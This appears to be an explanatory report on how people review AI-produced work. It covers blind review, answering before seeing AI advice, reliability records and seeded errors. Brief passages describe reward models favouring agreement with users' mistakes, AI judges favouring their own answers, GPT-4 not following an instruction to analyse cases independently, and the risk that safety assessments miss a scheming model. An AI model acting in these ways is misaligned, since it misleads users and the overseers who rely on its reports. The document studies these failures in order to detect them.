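Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models to see how often they favor agreeing with a user's mistake. For each question, they used 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The answers that agreed received the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common.

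On the other questions, the same procedure made corrections more common, so training on human preferences can strengthen good judgement as well as bad. These measurements concern agreement with false beliefs, so they do not show how often current reward models favour assertive or polished text.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that hiring several raters and keeping only the judgements they agree on may not remove the bias, because raters who work under the same conditions can be biased in the same way. If a confident but wrong answer impresses all of them, their agreement makes it look more reliable. Rewards from a sound automatic check avoid this problem, but they are hardest to obtain for open-ended work.

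### Errors that reviewers are least likely to catch

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One plan is to have AI agents do more and more of this research, with each generation helping to show that the next is safe. The result would be an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own (scheming).

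Bowkis and colleagues argue that such an assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if no agent tried to sabotage it. Much of the research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and where human judgement is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how much an experiment on a small, safe model reveals about a more powerful one. Recognising a bus in a picture is also fuzzy, because it is hard to define a bus exactly, but people do it reliably.

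According to this argument, training should remove the errors that people notice and leave the rest. Suppose a model makes ten errors per hundred tasks, five obvious and five subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but 20% of the subtle ones. Training on the reviewers' feedback would then remove nine-tenths of the obvious errors but only a fifth of the subtle ones.

| Per hundred pieces of work | Before training | After training |
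|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 10 | 5.5 |
| Errors caught | 5.5 | 1.45 |
| Errors missed | 4.5 | 4.05 |
| Share of errors caught | 55% | 26% |

The number of errors that reviewers record falls by almost three-quarters, while the number they miss falls by only a tenth. The model is better, but its record has improved far more than its reliability. Reviewers catch a smaller share of errors even though they check as carefully as ever. The argument's conclusion can therefore follow even if trust does not spread.

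Some of the remaining errors may also be unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it. Agents can also produce research faster than people can read it, which puts pressure on reviewers to check each paper quickly.

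Even correct papers can lead to a wrong assessment when combined. Suppose the chance that a model is scheming starts at 50%, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall by a factor of 1,024 and the chance drops to about 0.1%. If all ten rely on the same questionable assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at about 33%. A reviewer could check each paper separately and still make the mistake of treating them as independent.

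In most fields, later events expose some of the mistakes that reviewers miss. A flaw in a contract may come to light when someone tries to enforce it, and physicists can find an error by repeating an experiment. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research can't rely on this, because the event that exposes a wrong safety assessment may be the release of a dangerous model.

They offer an argument rather than an experiment, and they acknowledge that many errors by current models are still relatively easy to catch. It is uncertain how quickly this will change. In one study they propose, a team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI assistance. The results would show which errors escape detection and which review methods catch the most.

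## Review procedures that change what the reviewer sees

In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, warnings and pay were not enough to make people find GPT-4's errors. An organisation can instead change what its reviewers see and when they see it. It can hide where the work came from, ask reviewers for their own answer first, have them score one quality at a time, or show them how often the system has been right at the same kind of task.

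### Hiding the source and its record

In a blind review, someone removes the name of the author or system, and any mention of past results, before the reviewer sees the work. The reviewer learns the source only after giving a verdict. This should prevent a halo effect based on reputation, like the one created by a Nobel laureate's name on a finance paper.

Most trials of blind review concern scientific papers. Kanu Okike and colleagues sent 119 experts a fake manuscript about surgical safety that contained five subtle errors. According to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016), 87% of reviewers who saw prestigious authors' names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who saw no names. Okike said in Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities* (2016) that the names also significantly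 raised seven of eight ratings, by about one point out of ten. But both groups found about the same number of errors, averaging fewer than one of the five.

Hiding the names made reviewers less generous but did not help them find more of the planted errors. This is a serious limitation for a supervisor who wants to catch an AI system's errors. However, both groups missed almost all of the planted errors, so the errors may have been too subtle to reveal a difference.

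Other trials have had mixed results. PLOS Blogs' *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review* lists ten randomised trials, most of which showed no effect. The largest, reported by Charles Fox and colleagues in *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (2023), covered 1,432 manuscripts at an ecology journal. Anonymous papers received lower ratings on average, and authors from richer or more English-proficient countries lost the advantage they had when reviewers knew who they were.

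According to PLOS Blogs, this result is less certain because the researchers were editors of the journal and do not seem to have published their analysis plan in advance. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) describes a field study at a conference on decision-making, where anonymity reduced disparities for Asian first authors but slightly lowered the scores of women and early-career applicants. Differences between individual reviewers mattered far more than whether they knew the author's name.

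Reputation also affects code reviews. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code, each labeled as the work of a junior or very senior engineer who had or had not used AI. The senior label raised ratings of quality, readability and security by an average of about 0.15 standard deviations. The AI label had no detectable effect, and neither label changed how many comments the engineers left.

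The AI label described a human author who had used a tool, so the experiment doesn't show how engineers would treat code written entirely by a famous AI system. Some engineers may also have overlooked the label. Almost all of them (98%) used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier study at a Chinese technology company in which reviewers who had not adopted AI rated engineers who used it as less competent.

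Blinding fails when the work reveals who produced it. Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, in *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, hid authors' names from 300 Google engineers during 5,217 reviews. In ordinary reviews, the engineers identified the author 77% of the time, most often from the part of the code or the nature of the change. In a special type of review, where Google chose reviewers at random from a long list, they did so only 5% of the time. The experiment did not test whether anonymity reduced bias.

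AI systems have recognisable styles too. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% for random guessing, and its accuracy stayed above 90% when another model had rephrased or translated the texts. People may be worse at this than a classifier, but a reviewer who reads one system's reports every day may learn to recognise its style.

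Some organisations use AI models as reviewers, but hiding who wrote an answer does not make these models impartial. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, then each ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. Revealing the names of the models slightly weakened this preference.

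Names can still influence AI reviewers in other settings. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that false labels shifted models' preference scores by up to 50 percentage points. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), labels changed the scores models gave to identical research proposals. An organisation that uses AI reviewers should therefore hide names and include reviewers from other developers, as Ansari and colleagues recommend.

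Blind review also hides useful information, since reviewers who know which system did the work may know which mistakes to look for. At Google, anonymity did not measurably lengthen reviews, but 36% of participants thought it had slowed them down, and it made direct conversations with authors harder. If an office uses only one AI system, reviewers will know the source unless the office mixes in work by people.

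### Answering before seeing the system's answer

In one procedure, reviewers study the case and write down an answer before they see the system's output. They can then keep or change their answer. This is meant to reduce automation bias, because reviewers have to look for evidence before there is any advice to follow.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice also gives reviewers a chance to notice that they don't know. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants withheld judgement about 35% of the time without AI advice, but 1% of the time with it. When correct answers earned money, those who saw the advice withheld judgement 7% of the time.

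A cognitive forcing function is a procedure that makes people think before they can continue. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. The three forcing functions made participants answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, some with a confidence level as well, and the rest had no AI.

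The table shows how well they picked the ingredient.

| | No AI | AI with immediate explanation | AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, its advice lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points, and the forcing functions recovered 19 of them. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the recovery can't be attributed entirely to answering first.

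Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, participants were right about 72% of the time with immediate explanations and 67% of the time with forcing. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. At these rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the system is wrong in more than about 21% of cases. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, forcing lowers overall accuracy by almost 4 points.

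The 5-point loss is only a rough estimate, because the overall averages did not differ significantly. But it suggests that organisations should have reviewers answer first only in a system's weak areas, or for decisions where following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which doctors did not benefit from answering before they saw a language model's opinion. The 70 doctors worked on difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

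The AI's advice was mostly good, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it. The trial therefore provides more evidence about the drawbacks of answering first when a system is right than about how well answering first protects reviewers from a system's errors.

The doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat together with the case. GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering their answers, but the transcripts suggest it did not. This creates another way for the procedure to fail, because an AI that has read a doctor's mistake may repeat it, and their agreement will then look like independent confirmation.

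*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) addresses the same danger. It instructs the AI to let clinicians choose whether to share their assessment at the start or have the AI analyse the case first. A simpler safeguard is for reviewers to write down their answers where the system can't read them.

Advice also affects people who have already committed to an answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final one. A statistical model of the final estimates put a weight of 0.55 on the participant's own first estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. Ignoring the model's constant term, a participant who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 60% would give a final estimate of about 37%.

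Participants moved towards the AI's estimate whether this made theirs better or worse, and they seemed to give it more weight when they were short of time. Combining two estimates can still be sensible, since the average of two independent estimates is often better than either alone.

The effect of answering before seeing the AI's response also seems to depend on the reviewer. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) had eye doctors make a diagnosis before they saw an AI system's response. After seeing it, consultants and fellows improved significantly, but residents, the least senior group, did not. However, the residents had little room to improve because their first choice was already right 90% of the time.

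*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of becoming violent. They failed especially for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy such thinking benefited more from forcing functions on average. These findings are a problem because forcing functions are meant to help reviewers who would otherwise think too little.

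Adding warnings to advice may not help reviewers tell good advice from wrong advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), all 400 participants answered questions before they saw advice from a language model. Some of the advice came with a disclaimer or highlighting on uncertain words, and some left participants to work out the recommended answer themselves. These changes reduced reliance on wrong advice, but they generally reduced reliance on good advice too. Only the disclaimer helped participants tell the two apart, and only on logical reasoning questions.

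Reviewers can't write their own version of a long report before reading the system's, so they need a different approach. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task before judging its draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work feel more demanding. Questions about what would happen if a step changed were less effective, and asking both kinds brought no clear benefit.

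Participants nevertheless thought the what-if questions were more helpful. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). People who liked or trusted a system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong. A manager who keeps only the procedures that staff like may therefore discard effective ones.

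Answering first also takes time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors asked to answer first took 57 seconds longer per case, but the difference was not statistically significant. After the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the procedure, the difference rose to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and was significant.

### Scoring one quality at a time

In quality-by-quality scoring, a reviewer scores every report on one quality before moving to the next quality, whereas most people would finish one report before starting the next. With 20 AI-written reports, for example, the reviewer scores the accuracy of all 20, then shuffles them and scores their sources, and does the same for reasoning and clarity. The reviewer doesn't look at earlier scores along the way, and gives the overall verdict last.

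A reviewer can judge one quality across all the reports, such as the writing, before moving on to another, such as the sources. This is meant to prevent a halo effect, such as when fluent writing makes a report's sources seem better. By the time the reviewer checks a report's sources, they have looked at many other reports and may have forgotten how well this one was written. They also compare its sources with those of other reports rather than with its own prose.

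Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony developed a related procedure, the mediating assessments protocol, for strategic decisions such as whether to buy another company. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, they advise managers to choose in advance which qualities matter, judge each one independently on the facts, and make the final decision only after completing every assessment. In an interview quoted in the NZ Herald, Kahneman said one of the protocol's essential purposes was "basically to delay intuition".

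Managers using the protocol still rely on intuition for the final decision. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, an extract from a later book, presents it mainly as a way to reduce noise, or unwanted variation in judgements, which is a broader aim than preventing halo effects. The three researchers drew on studies of hiring, so the protocol's value for reviewing AI work is an extrapolation.

Experiments on workplace ratings have given mixed results on whether scoring everyone on one quality before moving on to the next reduces the halo effect. The results are also hard to interpret, because scores can correlate less due to random mistakes as well as a weaker halo effect.

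Giving each quality its own score is not enough to prevent bias. In Okike and colleagues' trial, prestigious names raised seven of eight separate ratings, and Ansari and colleagues found that models favoured their own answers with or without five criteria to score. But these experiments did not have reviewers score one quality across all items before starting the next, so they do not test the full procedure.

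Scoring reports one quality at a time may stop the good writing in one report from raising that report's other scores. But when one AI system produced all the reports, they all benefit equally from the reviewer's high opinion of the system, and shuffling them can't remove that shared advantage. The reviewer would need to score them against a fixed standard, or alongside unlabelled work from other sources.

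The procedure is also slow. With 20 reports and four qualities, the reviewer opens reports 80 times instead of 20. This is practical for short answers but not for long contracts, where the reviewer would have to reread much of the text each time.

Averaging a reviewer's scores can hide an error that the reviewer found. A contract that scores 9 out of 10 each for clarity, structure and completeness but 2 for legal accuracy averages 7.25, although no lawyer should approve it. Organisations can avoid this by setting a minimum score for each essential quality. They also need to choose the scored qualities carefully, because reviewers may overlook a fault that none of them covers.

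### A reliability record for each kind of task

To keep a reliability record, an organisation divides the system's work into kinds of task, has experts check a random sample of each, and shows reviewers the results beside new work of the same kind. For example, a lawyer might see that the system got 6 of 43 unusual notice periods wrong. The record is meant to make the lawyer less likely to judge the system's reliability on these clauses by its success at other tasks.

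A single record for all tasks can be badly misleading. If a system handles 900 items in a strong area with 99% accuracy and 100 items in a weak area with 60% accuracy, its overall accuracy is about 95%, far above its accuracy in the weak area.

| | Items | Correct | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong area | 900 | 891 | 9 | 99% |
| Weak area | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Combined | 1,000 | 951 | 49 | 95.1% |

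A reviewer who sees only the combined error rate will expect errors in about 5% of the weak area's items, when the actual rate there is 40%. The reviewer will also expect about five times too many errors in the strong area. With separate records for each area, the reviewer could focus on the weak one, which makes up a tenth of the work but contains 40 of the 49 errors.

Each record needs enough checked items to be worth trusting. If the system makes errors at a rate p, and its errors are independent, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen items is

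(1 − p)ⁿ

To have 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, the organisation needs enough error-free items that a run this good would happen no more than 5% of the time if the rate really were p. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The top of the fraction is almost exactly −3, and for small p the bottom is close to −p. The required number is therefore about 3 / p, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that the error rate is below 2%, an organisation needs to check about 3 / 0.02 = 150 items (the exact number is 149) and find no errors.

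A single error in the sample raises the required sample size to 236 items. The calculation also assumes that the checkers catch every error. If they catch only 80%, the organisation needs about 186 items in which they find nothing wrong.

Ten kinds of task would need about 1,500 checks, and a few good results could still be due to luck. If the error rate were exactly 2% in all ten, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass 149 checks without an error. Finding a very weak area takes far fewer checks. If the system makes errors in 40% of cases, the chance of finding none in six checks is below 5%. An organisation can therefore start with a few checks on every kind of task and save the long runs for areas where it wants to relax its review.

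### How people respond to reliability information

In most experiments on reliability displays, participants see the AI's confidence in a single answer rather than its record at a kind of task. Dreyfuss and Raux's adoption experiment comes closer to testing a record, because participants saw results for two labelled sets of problems. Most learned to divide the work correctly.

Showing reviewers the AI's confidence has had less clear effects. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles with predictions from an AI. Those who saw its estimated probabilities recovered from 37.5% of its wrong predictions, compared with 16.2% of those who saw explanations written by a language model. But they also agreed less often with its correct predictions (75.8% against 84.2%). Neither measure differed significantly across the kinds of support. The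 AI's predictions raised accuracy from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%, but there was no evidence that any of the extra information helped.

More detailed warnings can make reviewers check less. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing how unsure a language model was. Marking uncertainty on small pieces of text made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect its errors. Marking uncertainty about relationships stated in the answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They seem to have relied on the markings to tell them where the AI might be wrong.

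A more accurate display does not always make people's confidence more accurate. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) measured the gap between participants' confidence and how often they were right. The gap narrowed from 0.063 to 0.041 for participants who saw the AI's original confidence figures, went from 0.062 to 0.068 for those who saw recalibrated figures, and stayed at 0.067 for those who saw confidence shown as categories. These results do not show whether participants caught more of the AI's errors.

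Reviewers who are told that a system has been 60% accurate can expect many of its answers to be wrong, but they can't tell which ones. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Warnings may also work only under that condition, so an organisation should also give reviewers a practical way to check answers, such as the source document or a test they can run.

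Showing reviewers an accuracy figure of 99% could encourage complacency, as constant reliability did in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment. That risk may be acceptable if the figure is right and errors do little harm, but not if a rare error could be serious.

### Setting task boundaries and updating the record

A record can hide a weakness if it combines two kinds of work that the system handles differently. An organisation that doesn't know in advance how to separate them can start with broad categories and note the features of each checked item, such as its length, file type and subject. If errors cluster around one feature, the organisation can split the category by that feature.

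Suppose checkers find 8 errors in 100 contracts, and 6 of them are among the 20 contracts that came as scanned images. The error rate is 30% for scanned contracts and 2.5% for the rest. If scanning made no difference, the chance of finding at least 6 of the 8 errors among the scanned contracts would be about 1 in 1,400.

That is strong evidence if the checkers suspected scanned documents from the start. If they compared 30 independent features of this size and reported the most striking one, the chance that at least one would show such a cluster by luck is about 2%. They should confirm the pattern on new contracts before they rely on the boundary. Until then, it is safer to treat scanned contracts as a weak area, since the main downside is some extra checking.

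Reviewers also need to tell which category an item belongs to before they know whether the answer is right. "Contracts with a hidden exception" may describe the system's mistakes perfectly, but a reviewer would have to find the exception first. "Contracts with more than two amendments" is less precise, but a reviewer can use it by counting the amendments.

Smaller categories are not always better, because each new one needs its own sample. At 150 checks per category, an organisation with limited staff will soon have many records based on too few checks to be useful. Even a narrow category can contain surprises, as Kelly and colleagues' families of similar prompts did, so a record of its error rate can't guarantee that any single item is correct.

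A system's accuracy record becomes unreliable when its model changes. A run of 150 correct items from the old version does not show that the new version's error rate is below 2%. Changes to the system's instructions, tools or source documents can have the same effect. Each record should include the version and settings that produced it, and reviewers should return to closer checking after a change.

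The organisation can save some work by testing the new version on items it has already checked. For tasks with definite answers, it can compare the results with the existing answer key automatically. Reports and legal arguments need fresh review, because a different text may be equally good or contain a new mistake. Old items become less useful if the developer has trained the new model on them, or if staff have adjusted its instructions until it got those items right. A random sample of new work avoids both problems, but people have to check it before the next update.

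## Review procedures that test reviewers and record errors

A reliability record measures how often an AI system is wrong, but not how often its reviewers notice. An organisation can measure how often they notice by placing known errors, called seeded errors, among real items. A law firm might take a sound contract, change the notice period from 90 days to 9 and put it in the queue, where the reviewer handles it like any other. After the reviewer gives a verdict, the firm explains that the error was seeded, points it out if the reviewer missed it, and withdraws the contract so that it can't reach a client. The firm then counts how many seeded errors reviewers caught in each kind of task.

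### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Seeds may also help reviewers find real errors, because people are worse at spotting things that rarely occur. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published an experiment in which volunteers searched simulated X-ray images of baggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the target objects when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. This effect becomes a bigger problem as AI systems improve, because reviewers have fewer errors to find.

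Parasuraman and colleagues found no clear effect of rarity in a small flight-simulator experiment, but the body of evidence from visual search is much larger. It also helps show whether rarity makes people less able to recognise a target or more reluctant to report one.

Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a person can tell targets from harmless items. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. In the standard version,

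share of targets reported = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of harmless items reported = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 reports 84% of errors and wrongly flags 16% of sound items. If c rises to 1, the same reviewer reports only 50% of errors and flags 2% of sound items. The reviewer is as good as before at telling the two apart, but now misses half of the errors.

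*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting a target was about 1.8 standard deviations higher, but their sensitivity did not detectably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because the less precise studies tended to report the most extreme results, a common sign of publication bias.

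The shift was larger when people received feedback after every trial. People probably learn to expect nothing when almost every message confirms that there was nothing to find. But reluctance may not fully explain the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention.

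### Whether seeds help people find real errors

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested seeding on students who searched for a letter T among similar L shapes. Only 10% of the 250 real displays contained a T. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback. For some students, these were scattered among the real ones and always contained a T. For others, they came in one block, and half contained a T. Both arrangements helped students find more of the Ts in the real displays, and false alarms remained rare. Students also spent about 8% longer on displays without a T.

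The benefit depended on what the seeds looked like. In a second experiment, 160 students searched for either a T or an O. When all the seeds contained the same letter, students found more real examples of that letter but no more of the other. In a later experiment, one letter appeared in 80% of the seeds and the other in 20%. Detection of the letter in most of the seeds rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which was not statistically significant. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the seeds, which may explain the difference.

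A reviewer who sees only seeded arithmetic errors may therefore get better at finding arithmetic errors but no better at finding a false assumption. Searching for letters on a screen is very different from reviewing contracts, and Becker and colleagues think seeds from one broad category, such as weapons, might help people find other items in that category. But other research also suggests people respond to how common each type of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

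Reviewing seeded items takes time that an organisation could spend on a second reviewer. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared these two uses of time at the same workload. Australian clinics already had two radiologists read each mammogram, with a third to settle disagreements. Chen and Howe tested this system with volunteers searching artificial images, and also tested one in which a single person read each image and spent the time saved on seeded images. With blurred discs that resembled tumours, seeding increased both correct detections and false alarms, leaving sensitivity about the same. They had hoped to recommend a clinical trial but decided against it. The test had only seven pairs of first readers.

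*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes the same drawback in earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues, where bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased both detection and false alarms. That may be worthwhile if a false alarm takes a minute to dismiss and a missed error leads to a lawsuit.

The seeds in these experiments were also far more frequent than most firms would tolerate. Scattered seeds raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25% in Becker and colleagues' first experiment, and seeds raised it from 4% to 44% in Chen and Howe's. A firm that seeds one contract in fifty can still measure its reviewers, but the seeds may not make them more alert.

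### Airport screening and unrealistic seeds

Airports have for years tested baggage screeners with fake threats, a practice called threat image projection. Software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns at once that the threat was fictional. At many airports under European Union rules, screeners who catch too few of these images must take more training and pass a test before they return to work. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not.

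Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, examined the quality of the seeds at one European airport, where screeners caught 88% of them. Fifty-one professional screeners rated 600 of the images, and their ratings implied that 34% of the airport's seeds were unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, and others lay where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. When the software placed the threat among loose items in a tray, 65% of the images were unrealistic, compared with 8% when it placed the threat in a bag.

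Unrealistic seeds are probably easier to catch, so the 88% detection rate probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. If they caught every unrealistic seed (34% of the total), their rate for the realistic ones would be (0.88 − 0.34) / 0.66, or 82%, and they would miss 18% of realistic threats instead of 12%. The scores can still help compare screeners, because people who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test.

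Results can be much worse in covert tests, in which people try to carry prohibited items through a checkpoint. Citing an unnamed source, Good Morning America reported in 2017 that screeners at American airports had failed about 80% of one set of tests. The official results are secret, although GAO's *Aviation Security* confirms that covert tests that year found deficiencies in screeners' performance. These tests also cover equipment and procedures, so the 80% figure is not comparable with the 88%.

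Planted test items are useful only if someone collects the results. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2016 that some airports had not reported their screeners' test data to the Transportation Security Administration as its policy required. The agency's officials also said they did not systematically analyse the results for national trends. GAO recommended that the agency both collect the data and analyse it for such trends.

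### From seeds to a detection rate

Programmers have long used the same idea. In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting known bugs in a program and using the share that testers found to estimate how many real bugs remained. If reviewers catch s of S seeds and find n real errors, the estimated total number of real errors is

N = n × S / s

Suppose a team reviews an AI system's work in mathematics and policy analysis, with 20 errors planted in each. Reviewers catch 19 of the planted errors in mathematics but only 12 in policy, a detection rate of 60%. They also find 24 real errors in the policy work. If they catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, the policy work contained about 24 × 20 / 12 = 40 real errors, and they probably missed 16. Combining the two fields would give a detection rate of 31 out of 40, or 78%, and obscure most of the weakness in the policy review.

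Twenty seeds give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 20 runs from about 39% to 78%, so the number of missed errors could be anywhere from about 7 to 38. The estimate also depends on real errors being as easy to find as the seeds. If reviewers catch 60% of seeds but only 40% of real errors, the true total is 60 and reviewers have missed 36.

Realistic seeded errors are harder to make for policy analysis than for arithmetic. Editing one sentence of a fluent report may change the style enough to reveal the seeded error. The safest source is the system's own past errors, which the team can put into similar work once an expert has found them. This sample is still biased, because it leaves out the subtlest errors, which nobody has found yet. Reviewers should know that some errors are seeded, as they did in Chen and Howe's experiment, because discovering a secret test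 could damage their trust in their employer.

AI researchers also use planted errors. Akhtar's trial in Pakistan used medical advice that contained them. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT to test human and AI reviewers.

### Showing reviewers real failures in training

Seeds measure reviewers during their ordinary work, but a team can also expose new reviewers to a system's failures before they start. The trainer collects errors the system has made, mixes them with good work and has trainees review everything without telling them which items are wrong. The trainer then reveals the errors, including those the trainees accepted.

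In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested whether people check an automated aid more carefully after seeing it fail. The 24 participants managed a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could be wrong, but only one group saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. That group later looked up more of the readings needed to check the aid's advice, which is evidence that seeing a failure has an effect that a warning alone does not. But the training did not fully protect people from following a wrong diagnosis.

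The benefit may not extend to new kinds of failure. Related work by Bahner and Manzey suggests that people become more careful mainly with the function that failed in training. A person who has seen an aid diagnose faults wrongly may check its diagnoses but still trust it to raise the alarm. Becker and colleagues' results with letters suggest the same. Reviewers of an AI system who see only invented citations in training may check every citation but accept a bad argument.

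A team can test whether training carries over to other kinds of failure by leaving one kind out. For example, it might train reviewers on invented sources and wrong figures, then plant both in their work along with conclusions that do not follow from the evidence. If the trained reviewers catch more invented sources and wrong figures but no more unsupported conclusions, the training has not carried over. Trainers should also show the system's successes as often as they actually occur, because research on system-wide trust suggests that people who see many failures in one function may lose trust in others that work well.

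### Accountability for accuracy

Reviewers may check more carefully if they expect to justify their decisions. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 2000 with students who used an imperfect automated aid in a simulated flight task. Students who were told they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than students who were not accountable. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as response time, did not have the same benefit.

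Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights where they could make the same kinds of error, and accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their own performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. However, the experimenters did not assign that feeling, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to report it. Professionals may also already feel responsible, in which case accountability imposed by an employer would add less. Wilkins notes in a thesis on the subject that most research on accountability concerns people's dealings with other people, not with automation.

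An employer can easily reward reviewers for the wrong thing. Suppose 10% of a system's reports contain an error. One reviewer spends ten minutes on each report and catches 80% of the errors, while another spends four minutes and catches 50%.

| In an eight-hour day | Ten minutes each | Four minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Reports reviewed | 48 | 120 |
| Errors caught | About 4 | 6 |
| Errors missed | About 1 | 6 |
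| Reports that go out wrong | 2% | 5% |

A manager who counts finished reports or errors caught will prefer the faster of two reviewers. Only the share of errors missed shows the difference between them, and the manager can't see missed errors without planting known errors or having an expert check the work later.

The manager holds reviewers accountable for accuracy by telling them before they start that they will have to explain some of their decisions, chosen at random. The manager should count sound work they rejected as well as errors they accepted, or reviewers can protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful. In a 1999 research review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability works best when people do not know which answer their audience wants. So a reviewer who answers to the executive who bought the AI system may find reasons to approve its work.

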